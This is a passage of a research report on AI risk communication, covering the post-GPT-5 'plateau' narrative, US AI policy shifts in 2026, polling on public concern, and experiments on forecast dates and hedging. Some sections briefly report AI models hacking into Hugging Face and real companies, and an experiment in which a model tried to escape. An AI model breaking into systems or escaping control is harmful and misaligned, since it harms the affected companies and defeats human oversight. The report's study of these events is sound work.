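| H20 chip sales, August 2025 | Looser | Promise of licences in July | Very small |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Stricter | Veto of a stricter bill in 2024 | Perhaps none |
| EU delay proposal, November 2025 | Looser | Business lobbying and late standards | Very small |
| Order against state laws, December 2025 | Looser | Failed attempt in Congress | Small |

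No major policy decision in the six months after GPT-5's release clearly came from the plateau narrative. Effects that left no record are hard to rule out, since an official who decided in August 2025 not to bother with a proposal on AGI wouldn't have announced it.

### Better models, then a security scare

The narrative became much less convincing when stronger models arrived. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days later, and OpenAI followed with GPT-5.2 in December. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in January that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 felt like "an inflection point", because a small improvement had suddenly made many harder programming problems solvable. METR's measurements had never shown a stall. METR described OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November, as an "on-trend" improvement, with a time horizon of two hours and 42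 minutes.

The damage to AI safety's credibility lasted about four months among people who used AI for programming. The wider public probably took longer to notice. Newspapers were still reporting in January that *AI 2027* had pushed back its dates.

The Trump administration changed course on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them. The Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank in Cairo, links the change to AI's growing ability to run automated cyberattacks on thousands of systems at once. Just Security, a legal website, stressed that compliance was voluntary and that Trump couldn't lawfully have created a licensing system without authority from Congress.

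Ten days later the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. Lawfare reported in October 2026 that the Commerce Department had used export controls to force the withdrawal, and that the models became available again on 1 July.

Some people doubted that the government really feared the models. A reader of Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that it was punishing Anthropic for the quarrel over military use. That explanation became harder to believe two weeks later, on 26 June, when OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group that officials had vetted. OpenAI said that this shouldn't become the long-term default, according to RANE's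 *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the decision as a sign that Anthropic hadn't been singled out. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) notes that the administration reportedly finished its "voluntary framework" in early August but didn't publish it.

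The narrative may have done lasting damage in the federal government, but it stopped influencing policy after about ten months. The way it ended gives safety advocates little comfort. Officials seem to have acted because of what AI could already do to computer systems, not because they had come to trust the people who warned them. The recovery also depended on the narrative being false, since each new model was evidence against the claim that AI had stopped improving. If 2027 ends without AGI, the critics will be right about the date, and a better model in 2028 won't change that.

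Krishnan's objection to the *AI 2027* title suggests that he hadn't changed his mind by November 2025. Sacks, who had attacked the doomers' predictions in August 2025, still hadn't changed his by September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic revived public fear of AI. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) quotes him saying "I think this is becoming a panic". By then he was attacking the motives behind the alarm. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he suggested the resignation was "orchestrated".

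## Does concern about AI risk follow perceived progress?

The American public's concern about AI doesn't seem to have followed progress closely since 2023. In March 2026, more Americans expected AI to do harm than before GPT-5 came out, although commentators had spent much of the time in between saying AI had stalled. People who dislike AI because they worry about their jobs or their children have little reason to change their minds when a predicted year passes without AGI. Fear of extinction is harder to track, but it got far more attention in September 2026, after warnings from inside the AI companies. Officials may respond more to news about what AI can do, though the evidence about them is mostly anecdotal.

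### Why the same question matters

If people worry about AI because they think it is improving quickly, their concern should have dipped after GPT-5's launch in August 2025 and risen again with the better models released that winter and in 2026. To test this, pollsters have to ask similar groups the same question before and after these releases.

Three polls from 2026 show how comparing answers to different questions can mislead. In March, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. In early June, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). In September, 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). YouGov's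 question didn't mention AI, Jain's was about whether extinction was likely, and Quinnipiac's was about how concerned people were by something that AI "could potentially" do. Putting the three results on one graph would make fear seem to fall by a third in spring and then nearly triple by September.

Survey results also depend on which answers are offered. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and notes that many people choose a middle answer if they can. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 52% chose "equal amounts of harm and good" and 39% said AI does more harm. Two months earlier, 55% chose "more harm" in Quinnipiac's survey, which offers no middle answer and asks about daily life. That 16-point gap is bigger than almost any change over time in the table below.

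Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random, because online panels that anyone can join sometimes give very wrong results. Anyone can join YouGov's panel, so its percentages are less reliable, but its trends are still informative if the panel's biases stay the same over time.

Few pollsters have asked about AI in the same words for long. Our World in Data (2026) counts two recurring YouGov surveys among the few sources on long-run trends, but they cover automation and whether robots will surpass human intelligence, not danger. YouGov (2025) asked about the most likely causes of human extinction a week after GPT-5's launch, but a single poll can't show whether fear of AI had just fallen.

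### The public before and after GPT-5

The longest useful series is in Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) has the best timing, with identical questions in April 2025 and March 2026. The second wave of Pulse, a large survey by the think tank Rethink Priorities, ended a few months before GPT-5 was released. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two waves from 2026 with mostly the same respondents. YouGov first asked more than 20,000 Americans its question about extinction in 2023 and repeated it that November (YouGov, 2023).

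| Kind of concern | Survey | Answer counted | Before GPT-5 | After GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General unease | Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | 38% (December 2022), 52% (August 2023), 51% (August 2024), 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| General unease | Quinnipiac University Poll | More harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
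| General unease | Gallup | More harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (May 2026) |
| General unease | Rethink Priorities | Worries "a fair amount" | 27% (mid-2024), 29% (early 2025) | |
| General unease | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Bad for the US over ten years | | 42% (February–March 2026), 39% (June–July 2026) |
| Extinction | YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (first poll, 2023), 43% (November 2023) | |
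| Regulation | Quinnipiac University Poll | Government isn't doing enough | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March 2026) |
| Regulation | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little | | 65% (February–March 2026), 68% (June–July 2026) |

In every poll series with readings before and after GPT-5's release, concern was at least as high afterwards. In Quinnipiac's polling, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose by 11 points, far more than sampling error could easily explain. The share expecting more good fell by only four points, while the share with no opinion fell by seven, so the rise may have come more from undecided people forming a view than from optimists changing their minds.

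Any loss of concern was either small or brief, but these figures can't rule out a short dip. If concern fell by five points in autumn 2025 and recovered by spring, Pew's June surveys would not show it. Quinnipiac's March poll may also have come too late to detect a dip, since it took place about four months after the release of the models that ended programmers' talk of a plateau.

The years before GPT-5 also fit poorly with the idea that concern follows perceived progress. AI improved greatly between 2023 and 2025, yet Pew's figure barely moved and Gallup's fell by nine points. Rethink Priorities estimated a 51% chance that a random American in early 2025 was more worried than one from mid-2024, where 50% would mean no change. Compared with someone from 2023, the chance was 57–59%, a modest increase. Even after that increase, 56% of respondents said they worried about AI only a little or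 not at all.

The best evidence for the theory is older. Between December 2022 and August 2023, the share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 percentage points. ChatGPT had come out at the end of November 2022, and millions of people were trying it. The rise looks like a reaction to visible progress, but prominent scientists and executives also began warning of extinction during those months, and the survey can't separate the two effects.

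The advances of early 2026 produced no such jump. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its waves, and the share expecting AI to be bad for the country fell slightly. The change wasn't statistically significant, but the 95% interval for the change in these people's answers runs from a fall of 5.1 points to a rise of 2.3, so a large increase in general pessimism between early spring and early summer is unlikely. This is true even though the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models just before the second wave began.

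### Did most people notice a plateau?

Unless people thought that AI progress had slowed, the absence of a dip in concern doesn't show that concern is independent of perceived progress. Most Americans probably didn't think it had slowed. In January 2026, when newspapers were reporting that the forecast in *AI 2027* had moved to a later date, six in ten voters thought that the use of AI was moving too quickly and only 6% thought it too slow, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. A month later, a survey by Pew Research Center (2026) found that majorities thought AI was advancing too quickly.

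So the months after GPT-5 are a weaker test than they seem. Talk of a plateau among journalists, investors and officials didn't reduce public concern, but that doesn't show what would happen if ordinary people came to believe that AI had stopped improving.

People also seem to expect only modest progress in AI. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked Americans to compare AI with professionals at various tasks, now and in ten years. For creating software, 34% said AI was already better and 37% expected it to be better in a decade. The figures were 26% and 28% for scientific research, and 47% and 45% for translation. They rose more for driving and surgery, to just over 20%. Some respondents may have largely repeated their first answers without thinking hard about ten years of progress. Still, few people who gave these answers can have expected AGI by 2027.

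Since 2023, Gallup has asked Americans how AI compares with people at several tasks. Fewer now think AI is worse at driving or giving medical advice, mostly because more think it is about as good. The share who think it is better has hardly changed.

A missed AGI date would contradict very few of these concerns. Someone who thinks AI is spreading too fast, and who never expected it to outperform a surgeon, could see no reason to reconsider if 2027 ended without AGI.

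### Jobs, data centres and other explanations

Worry about jobs is the most likely reason for the rise in unease. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans telling Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, a larger increase than in the share expecting harm. Among employed people, the share concerned that AI would make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that the share expecting fewer jobs over 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Gallup found a smaller rise, from 73% in 2025 to 79%.

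People may fear for their jobs because AI is getting better, so this explanation partly overlaps with perceived progress. But fear of job loss and fear of extinction can move separately. YouGov (2025) found that concern about AI ending the human race rose between March and mid-2025, while the share of Americans who expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry fell.

Personal experience of AI explains less. Only 29% of the heavy users in Annenberg's summer survey expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. If using AI made people less worried, concern should have fallen as AI spread. Yet NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who never used it in everyday life fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025, while concern rose. Perhaps people avoid AI because they already distrust it. Young adults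 have taken up AI readily, but the share who told Gallup that it does more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% in a year.

Opposition to building data centres locally rose from 49% to 61% between Annenberg's two waves. But the same people's views of AI's overall effect stayed about the same, so the growing opposition to data centres didn't much affect opinions of AI itself, at least within four months.

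In Annenberg's second wave, 61% of respondents expected AI to be bad for children's safety online. Only privacy drew a more negative response, at 69%. Annenberg had not asked either question in the spring, so these results show how strong the fears are but not whether they caused any change.

People also increasingly distrust AI developers. The share of Quinnipiac respondents who said the people developing AI didn't represent their interests rose from 37% to 47% over the same eleven months. The trend isn't purely a reaction to American politics, since the share of Australians who think AI's risks outweigh its benefits also rose, from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026, according to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026).

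Support for regulation draws on all these worries and doesn't require much fear. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 83% of people who expected AI to be very bad for the country said the government had done too little to regulate it, as did 43% of those who expected it to be very good. Safety advocates can be more confident that this support will survive a failed AGI prediction than that the public will agree with them about AGI.

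### The alarm of September 2026

Attention to catastrophic risk from AI rose sharply in September 2026, soon after news that AI agents had broken into real companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. About two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Within days, YouGov published similar reports from Britain, in *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, and from the United States, in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

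But general unease hardly changed. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, slightly fewer than in March. The alarm seems to have drawn attention to an extreme danger without making people think much worse of the AI they already used. Quinnipiac hadn't asked about human survival in its spring poll, so its 73% figure doesn't measure how much that fear had grown.

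Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is fair if even a slight risk counts, but it doesn't mean that most people expect a catastrophe, since 35% were only "somewhat" concerned and Jain's poll, three months earlier, found that 27% thought extinction likely. When asked in September to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Much of the public's fear is therefore about misuse, while safety advocates' best-known warnings are about losing control of AI.

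Fear that AI will end humanity has split along political lines since 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who worry about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same three years of progress, so progress alone can't explain why only liberals became more afraid. Conservatives may have taken their cue from President Trump, who opposed a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China, or liberals may have come to distrust an industry they saw as close to him. YouGov's figures don't show how much of the rise among liberals happened in September.

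The incidents, the resignation and the executives' statements came so close together that the polls can't separate their effects. News of real advances, such as AI's solution of a famous problem in mathematics, arrived around the same time and could also have alarmed people that month.

Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that, by the end of the month, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too quickly. This was one poll, and the difference between its 64% and Fox's six in ten shouldn't be read as a rise, because Fox had asked voters about the use of AI, not its development.

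Ortutay and Sanders (2026) also report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. One interviewee, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, was most worried about self-driving trucks taking his job.

Concern on this scale may still carry little political weight. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI extinction was likely but didn't put AI in their top two. They made up more than 90% of the voters who thought extinction was likely. The poll came before the September alarm, so AI may matter more to voters now.

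### Do officials and experts react more?

David Sacks declared the "Doomer narratives" wrong two days after GPT-5's launch, while the public's concern showed no lasting change. This is weak evidence that people close to power react more to news about AI's abilities than the public does, because it compares one unusually outspoken man with a poll that averages the answers of a thousand people, many of whom have never heard of GPT-5. Some of the officials who celebrated had also already doubted short timelines.

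A proper test would require interviewing the same legislators and officials in early 2025, that autumn and again in 2026. One survey of local US officials had waves in 2022 and 2023, so it is useful for studying the reaction to ChatGPT but not to GPT-5. The large surveys of AI researchers from 2023 and 2024 also predate GPT-5. Counting how often legislators mention AGI or extinction would be easier, but the count would include speeches that mock the idea of AGI as well as those that warn about it.

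The published forecasts of people who study AI risk are the closest thing to a repeated survey of experts. In 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their forecasts to later dates, and in 2026 they changed them to earlier ones. Ryan Greenblatt became less confident of very early dates during 2025. These experts' timelines clearly follow progress, far more closely than public unease does. Their concern about the danger did not fall when they became less confident in early dates. They are hardly typical, though, since all three were already working on AI risk before GPT-5 came out.

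An official who knows less about AI may find it harder to judge the danger of AGI separately from its predicted arrival date. A truck driver can worry about his job without anyone's forecast, but a minister deciding whether to prepare for AGI has to rely on other people's judgement of whether it is coming soon. If those people seem to have been wrong, the minister has little else to go on. This would fit the questions that Dave Kasten got in Washington after GPT-5, and the Trump administration's change of course in June 2026. But these are only two cases, and the data can't show whether most officials think this way.

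If 2027 passes without AGI and politicians lose interest in AI safety, they will probably be moving away from public opinion. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. But until AI ranks higher among voters' priorities, politicians who ignore them on this issue may face few political consequences.

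## Does naming a near date make people more concerned?

In the most direct test so far, people mostly didn't worry more about a danger two years away than about one thirty years away, though the test was about losing jobs, not extinction. Greater concern would be the obvious benefit of naming a near date, which exposes a forecaster to ridicule if the prediction fails. In focus groups, American conservatives found an account of something an AI had already done more persuasive than warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei.

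### Job loss by 2026, 2030 or 2060

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The predicted year was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The control group received no prediction. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, said how worried they were about losing work, and rated policies such as job retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income.

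Shorter timelines generally raised neither concern about job loss nor support for the policies, according to the abstract of Menon and Zhang's paper, reprinted in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, a psychological account of how people's sense of distance in time affects their judgement of risks, which suggests that job loss in two years might feel more real than job loss in 36. When they pooled the three groups that had read a prediction, they found more concern about unemployment caused by technology than in the control group, but no difference in policy preferences.

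UC Merced's press release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), first reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which doesn't fit the abstract. But it later says that only the 2060 version significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because people found that year more credible than an imminent one.

The 2060 result is weak evidence that advocates who name 2027 alarm people less than those who name a distant year. Comparing three dates with the control group gave up to a 14% chance that at least one would look significant by luck (1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14). The result is also rather odd, since someone who was 40 in 2024 will be 76 in 2060 and probably retired.

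The result also doesn't show that naming 2060 worried people more than naming 2026. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and the margin of error for the difference between two groups on a yes-or-no question would be about 5.6 percentage points. If the 2060 version raised worry by 6 points and the 2026 version by 5, only the 2060 effect would be statistically significant, even though the two effects were nearly the same.

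For the same reason, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from near dates, though probably not one of ten points. A campaign that had adopted the 2026 version would see its deadline arrive this month, with little evidence that the date had helped.

### Why an earlier year might not matter

Perhaps many people already expected AI to advance very soon. In a 2023 survey described in Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety*, the median American expected AI to have "general intelligence" within two years and to reach human level within five. Someone who believed that would have learned little from a warning about 2026 or 2030. But they wouldn't have found 2060 more credible, so this explanation conflicts with the one in the press release. It is also unclear how seriously to take the survey answers. One in ten respondents thought ChatGPT was sentient, and people YouGov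 polled in 2026 expected AI to improve only slightly at several professional tasks over the next decade.

People's views on automation policy may also be hard to change with any message. Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) describes three earlier experiments in which Zhang made people more aware of automation at work, but this didn't increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. If no warning about automation changes which policies people want, we can learn little about dates in particular from the failure of the 2026 version.

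Extinction could be different from job loss. Workers who expect to lose their jobs can retrain or save money, and may not think of asking the government for help. Individuals can't protect themselves from extinction, so a near date might give them more reason to demand action. Or it might make the whole idea less believable. Menon and Zhang's experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

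### Do warnings of extinction work?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closer to testing the effect of a near date for AGI. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly assigned each of them one of four readings. One was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose for its vivid near-future scenario. Another was by Stuart Russell, and a third was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Before reading, 42% of the experts had agreed that AGI was "too far away to be worth worrying about", so an argument that it was close should have been relevant to them.

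Field found no significant differences between the effects of the readings. Participants rated Russell's the most convincing. Some complained about naive extrapolation from a graph, which sounds like a response to Aschenbrenner. But only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per reading, so a gap of almost 30 percentage points between groups could be due to chance. The readings also differed in much more than their dates.

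*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports the least encouraging result for people who warn of extinction. It tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the most and the least compelling. The aim was to find out what would move them to sign a petition or contact a representative. Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

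This method only ranks messages against each other. Someone who found all 18 alarming would still have had to call some of them the least compelling, so a message that came last may still have had an effect. People in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups cared a great deal about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely connected the risk to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. That fits Menon and Zhang's finding that extra worry about unemployment didn't change policy preferences.

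Trippenbach and colleagues argue that *AI 2027* failed to mobilise the public because people underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario built on it feels unrealistic and is easy to dismiss. They didn't compare dates, and they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for their psychological explanations in the case of AI. Some of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which had already recommended jobs and relationships as themes based on its earlier polling.

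Extinction warnings can change what people believe, even if people rarely pick them as the most compelling message. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, mostly American and some British. Some participants read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of how capable AI is of causing such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The effect was almost the same in the third experiment (0.25), though the evidence was weaker when participants used a ten-point scale.

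Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the common accusation that safety advocates' talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. They found no consistent sign of this. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this just missed significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. The effect disappeared in the third and largest experiment. People thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

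A longer argument may raise concern more than a headline does. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes its case without naming a date, and then answered objections from a moderator and the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out or permanently disempower humanity, if companies were largely left alone, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them.

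These people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and they answered the second survey immediately afterwards, when they may have felt some pressure to agree. The speaker also co-wrote the study. The study is still a useful example of how an argument persuaded some newcomers without naming a year they could check.

### Company heads and a real break-in

The research firm Engagious used focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women to test two ways of making catastrophe seem plausible. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about the message. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a first round in late July, in which participants heard that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives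 didn't.

In the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with an account of a real incident. On 21 July OpenAI had disclosed that AI models it was testing had hacked into the company Hugging Face. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, quotes Altman calling it "a significant security incident". Most participants hadn't heard about the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that future dangers no longer seemed like implausible scaremongering.

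Focus groups are good for finding out how people reason about a message, but poor for estimating how many people it would persuade. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part, and there was no control group. Engagious also changed more in the script than the Hugging Face story. It replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and added an open admission that the risks sounded like science fiction. Either of these other changes could have made the audience more receptive.

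In the first round, participants supported all six policies Engagious proposed, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting, a "kill switch" for use in a crisis and stricter export controls on chips. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men feared that China wouldn't restrain itself if the United States did, but most of them supported a binding international agreement.

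Like the polls, this suggests support for regulation could survive a missed AGI date. Persuading people of the extinction risk would matter more for more drastic measures, such as a halt to AI development, which are hard to justify by present harms alone.

### Is a near date worth the exposure?

Incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in have a great advantage over forecasts. They have already happened, so a missed date can't discredit them. But advocates can still exaggerate what an incident proves, and people can draw opposite lessons from it. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, took the break-in as proof that AI safety needs openness and "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", whereas many safety advocates would rather restrict access to the most capable models. A movement that relies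 on incidents also has to wait for something to go wrong, which is little use if the first serious loss of control is too severe to recover from.

The effect of an appeal to authority depends a great deal on who the authority is. The experts in Field's study responded best to Russell, a fellow academic, while the conservatives in the focus groups were unmoved by three men who run AI companies. Quoting those men also ties the warning to their forecasts, including Musk's forecasts that have already proved wrong.

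The case for near dates is weaker than the case for incidents, but these experiments don't measure whether a date attracts readers, which may be its main benefit. Researchers ask participants to read a message. Outside an experiment, people have to notice the message first, and a year in the title can help, as it probably did for *AI 2027*. A date may attract readers without making them any more worried once they have read the argument.

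The experiments also tested ordinary citizens and AI experts, not the officials who decide what to do now and what to leave for their successors. A minister could reasonably treat AGI in 2028 as more urgent than AGI in 2060, even if most voters respond to both the same way. Advocates could share their probabilities with the minister in a private briefing, without putting a year on the cover of a public report.

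A better test would give people the same warning of extinction with a near date, a distant date or no date. Detecting a difference of three percentage points would take about 4,400 people in each group. The researchers would then have to survey the same people again after the near date had passed, to find out how much the failed prediction had reduced their trust.

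## Does hedging protect credibility when a date is missed?

Hedging gives some protection, especially when the forecaster hedges with numbers and readers see them. In several experiments, speakers who admitted uncertainty in advance lost less trust when they turned out to be wrong, and the admission itself did little harm to their credibility. Vague words such as "unlikely" worked less well than numbers. Outside the laboratory, though, hedged forecasts of catastrophe seem to reach fewer people, and the hedge is often dropped before the forecast reaches them.

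### The case for bluntness

The Effective Altruism Forum writer who looked into Kevin Roose's "crying wolf" accusation advised anyone predicting the date of AGI to emphasise their uncertainty. One commenter disagreed, arguing that governments are unlikely to act urgently if every warning is hedged. The commenter thought that advocates who sounded too sure would lose credibility only among technical experts, while the people who matter now are the public and policymakers. Another reader asked whether humanity could survive AGI without someone being accused of crying wolf. The writer agreed that some accusations were inevitable, but thought that hedging would give critics fewer grounds for them.

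Another commenter puts the chance of doom at about 90% if anyone builds AGI. They state that number because they have noticed that many people will gamble on a 10% chance of extinction, but very few on a 90% chance. They accept that people will call it a false alarm if humanity survives, since one-in-ten outcomes aren't uncommon.

Wennerberg has a different complaint, which is that careful wording makes people doubt that the researchers believe what they say. Buck Shlegeris's 20% chance that AI would disrupt normal life within a year appeared in a long post on X, where Wennerberg thinks "paragraphs of dry qualifiers" buried the danger. Joe Bernstein, a New York Times reporter, also wondered what kind of mind would expect the apocalypse and respond with a lengthy, carefully worded post. Most people who believed such a thing would be frantic, so calm looks like insincerity. (Wennerberg accepts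 that the researchers are sincere.)

Nate Soares makes a related argument about policy in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. Soares says that SB 1047, the California bill that Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, required little more than annual safety reports. He thinks such modest requirements looked "fishy" coming from people who feared extinction, and that politicians therefore took the bill for an ordinary attempt to regulate an industry. Someone who helped draft the bill concluded instead that a slightly weaker version might have passed.

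Soares's evidence for bluntness is mostly anecdotal. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals to endorse *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and five of them praised it strongly. But most of the elected officials they approached declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private wouldn't do so in public. Soares also says he objects to "cowardice" in a message's content, not its tone, and he accepts that overconfidence can cause a backlash. An advocate can follow his advice by saying plainly that AI might kill everyone and that nobody knows when.

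### Whose trust does a bold forecast spend?

The case for caution is partly about fairness. Suppose a bold prediction brings its author attention worth 10 points, but its failure later loses safety advocates 30 points of trust, shared equally among 20 people, including the author. The author gains 10 points and loses 1.5, so the prediction looks worthwhile to them, while the other 19 people lose a total of 28.5. Yudkowsky objected to the title of *AI 2027* for this kind of reason. The commenter who is willing to damage their own reputation is also risking other people's.

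The claim that policymakers don't mind overconfidence also looks doubtful. After GPT-5 was released, White House officials David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan used failed expectations against the "doomers". The two were not very sympathetic to the doomers before, but they gave other officials a reason to stop listening to them.

Other advocates can drop a researcher's qualifications as thoroughly as any newspaper. Under the same forum post, readers argued about a campaigning account on X that had publicised an experiment in which an AI model sometimes tried to escape. The account presented the result as a sign that "you and everyone you love might be dead soon". One of the researchers complained that this implied a real escape attempt, when they had set up the situation themselves. Another reader thought the summary was fair, because every short summary leaves out context. Even if that is true,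 a researcher who hedges carefully can still share the blame for a summary that omits the hedges.

### What hedging costs at the start

Giving a range mostly doesn't reduce people's trust in a source, as van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) found in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran four online experiments and one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a figure such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the figure, some also saw its minimum and maximum, and others read that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". All of them then rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

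| What participants read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| The figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The figure with a numerical range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The figure with a verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no significant difference to trust in the number or in its source, while the verbal warning lowered both. When van der Bles and colleagues combined the four online experiments, the range slightly reduced trust in the number but had almost no effect on trust in the source. On the BBC site, 1,531 readers rated an article about unemployment. Those who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" after the main figure trusted that figure, and the statisticians behind it, about as much as everyone else.

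In two of the experiments, a single word such as "estimated" or "around" didn't make people think a number was any less certain. The "may" in Dario Amodei's and Sam Altman's predictions might have as little effect, in which case it wouldn't protect either man's credibility if his prediction fails.

These experiments concerned facts about the present. The best evidence on forecasts is Gaertig and Simmons's *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018). In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people thought better of confident advisers than of those who said they were "not sure". But they didn't mind advice given as a probability or a range, and when choosing between two advisers, they more often chose the one whose advice was uncertain. An adviser can therefore say "there's a 35% chance" in a firm voice without being judged worse for it. However, according to Chicago Booth's *Why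 Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, people disliked it when a confident-seeming adviser added "probably".

People also seem willing to act on uncertain advice. Gaertig and Simmons (2023, *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied…*) had 17,615 people predict outcomes such as football scores and then offered them an adviser's best guess. Some participants also saw a range, for example a 75% chance that two teams would score between 30 and 60 points in total. In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more often when it came with a range, though the difference wasn't always significant.

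A minister deciding whether to restrict an industry is in a very different position from someone betting a dollar or two on football. Gaertig and Simmons also cite earlier research in which people preferred overconfident advisers when they couldn't easily check who was right. Nobody can check a prediction of AGI until its date arrives, so a forecaster may benefit from overconfidence for years before it damages their credibility.

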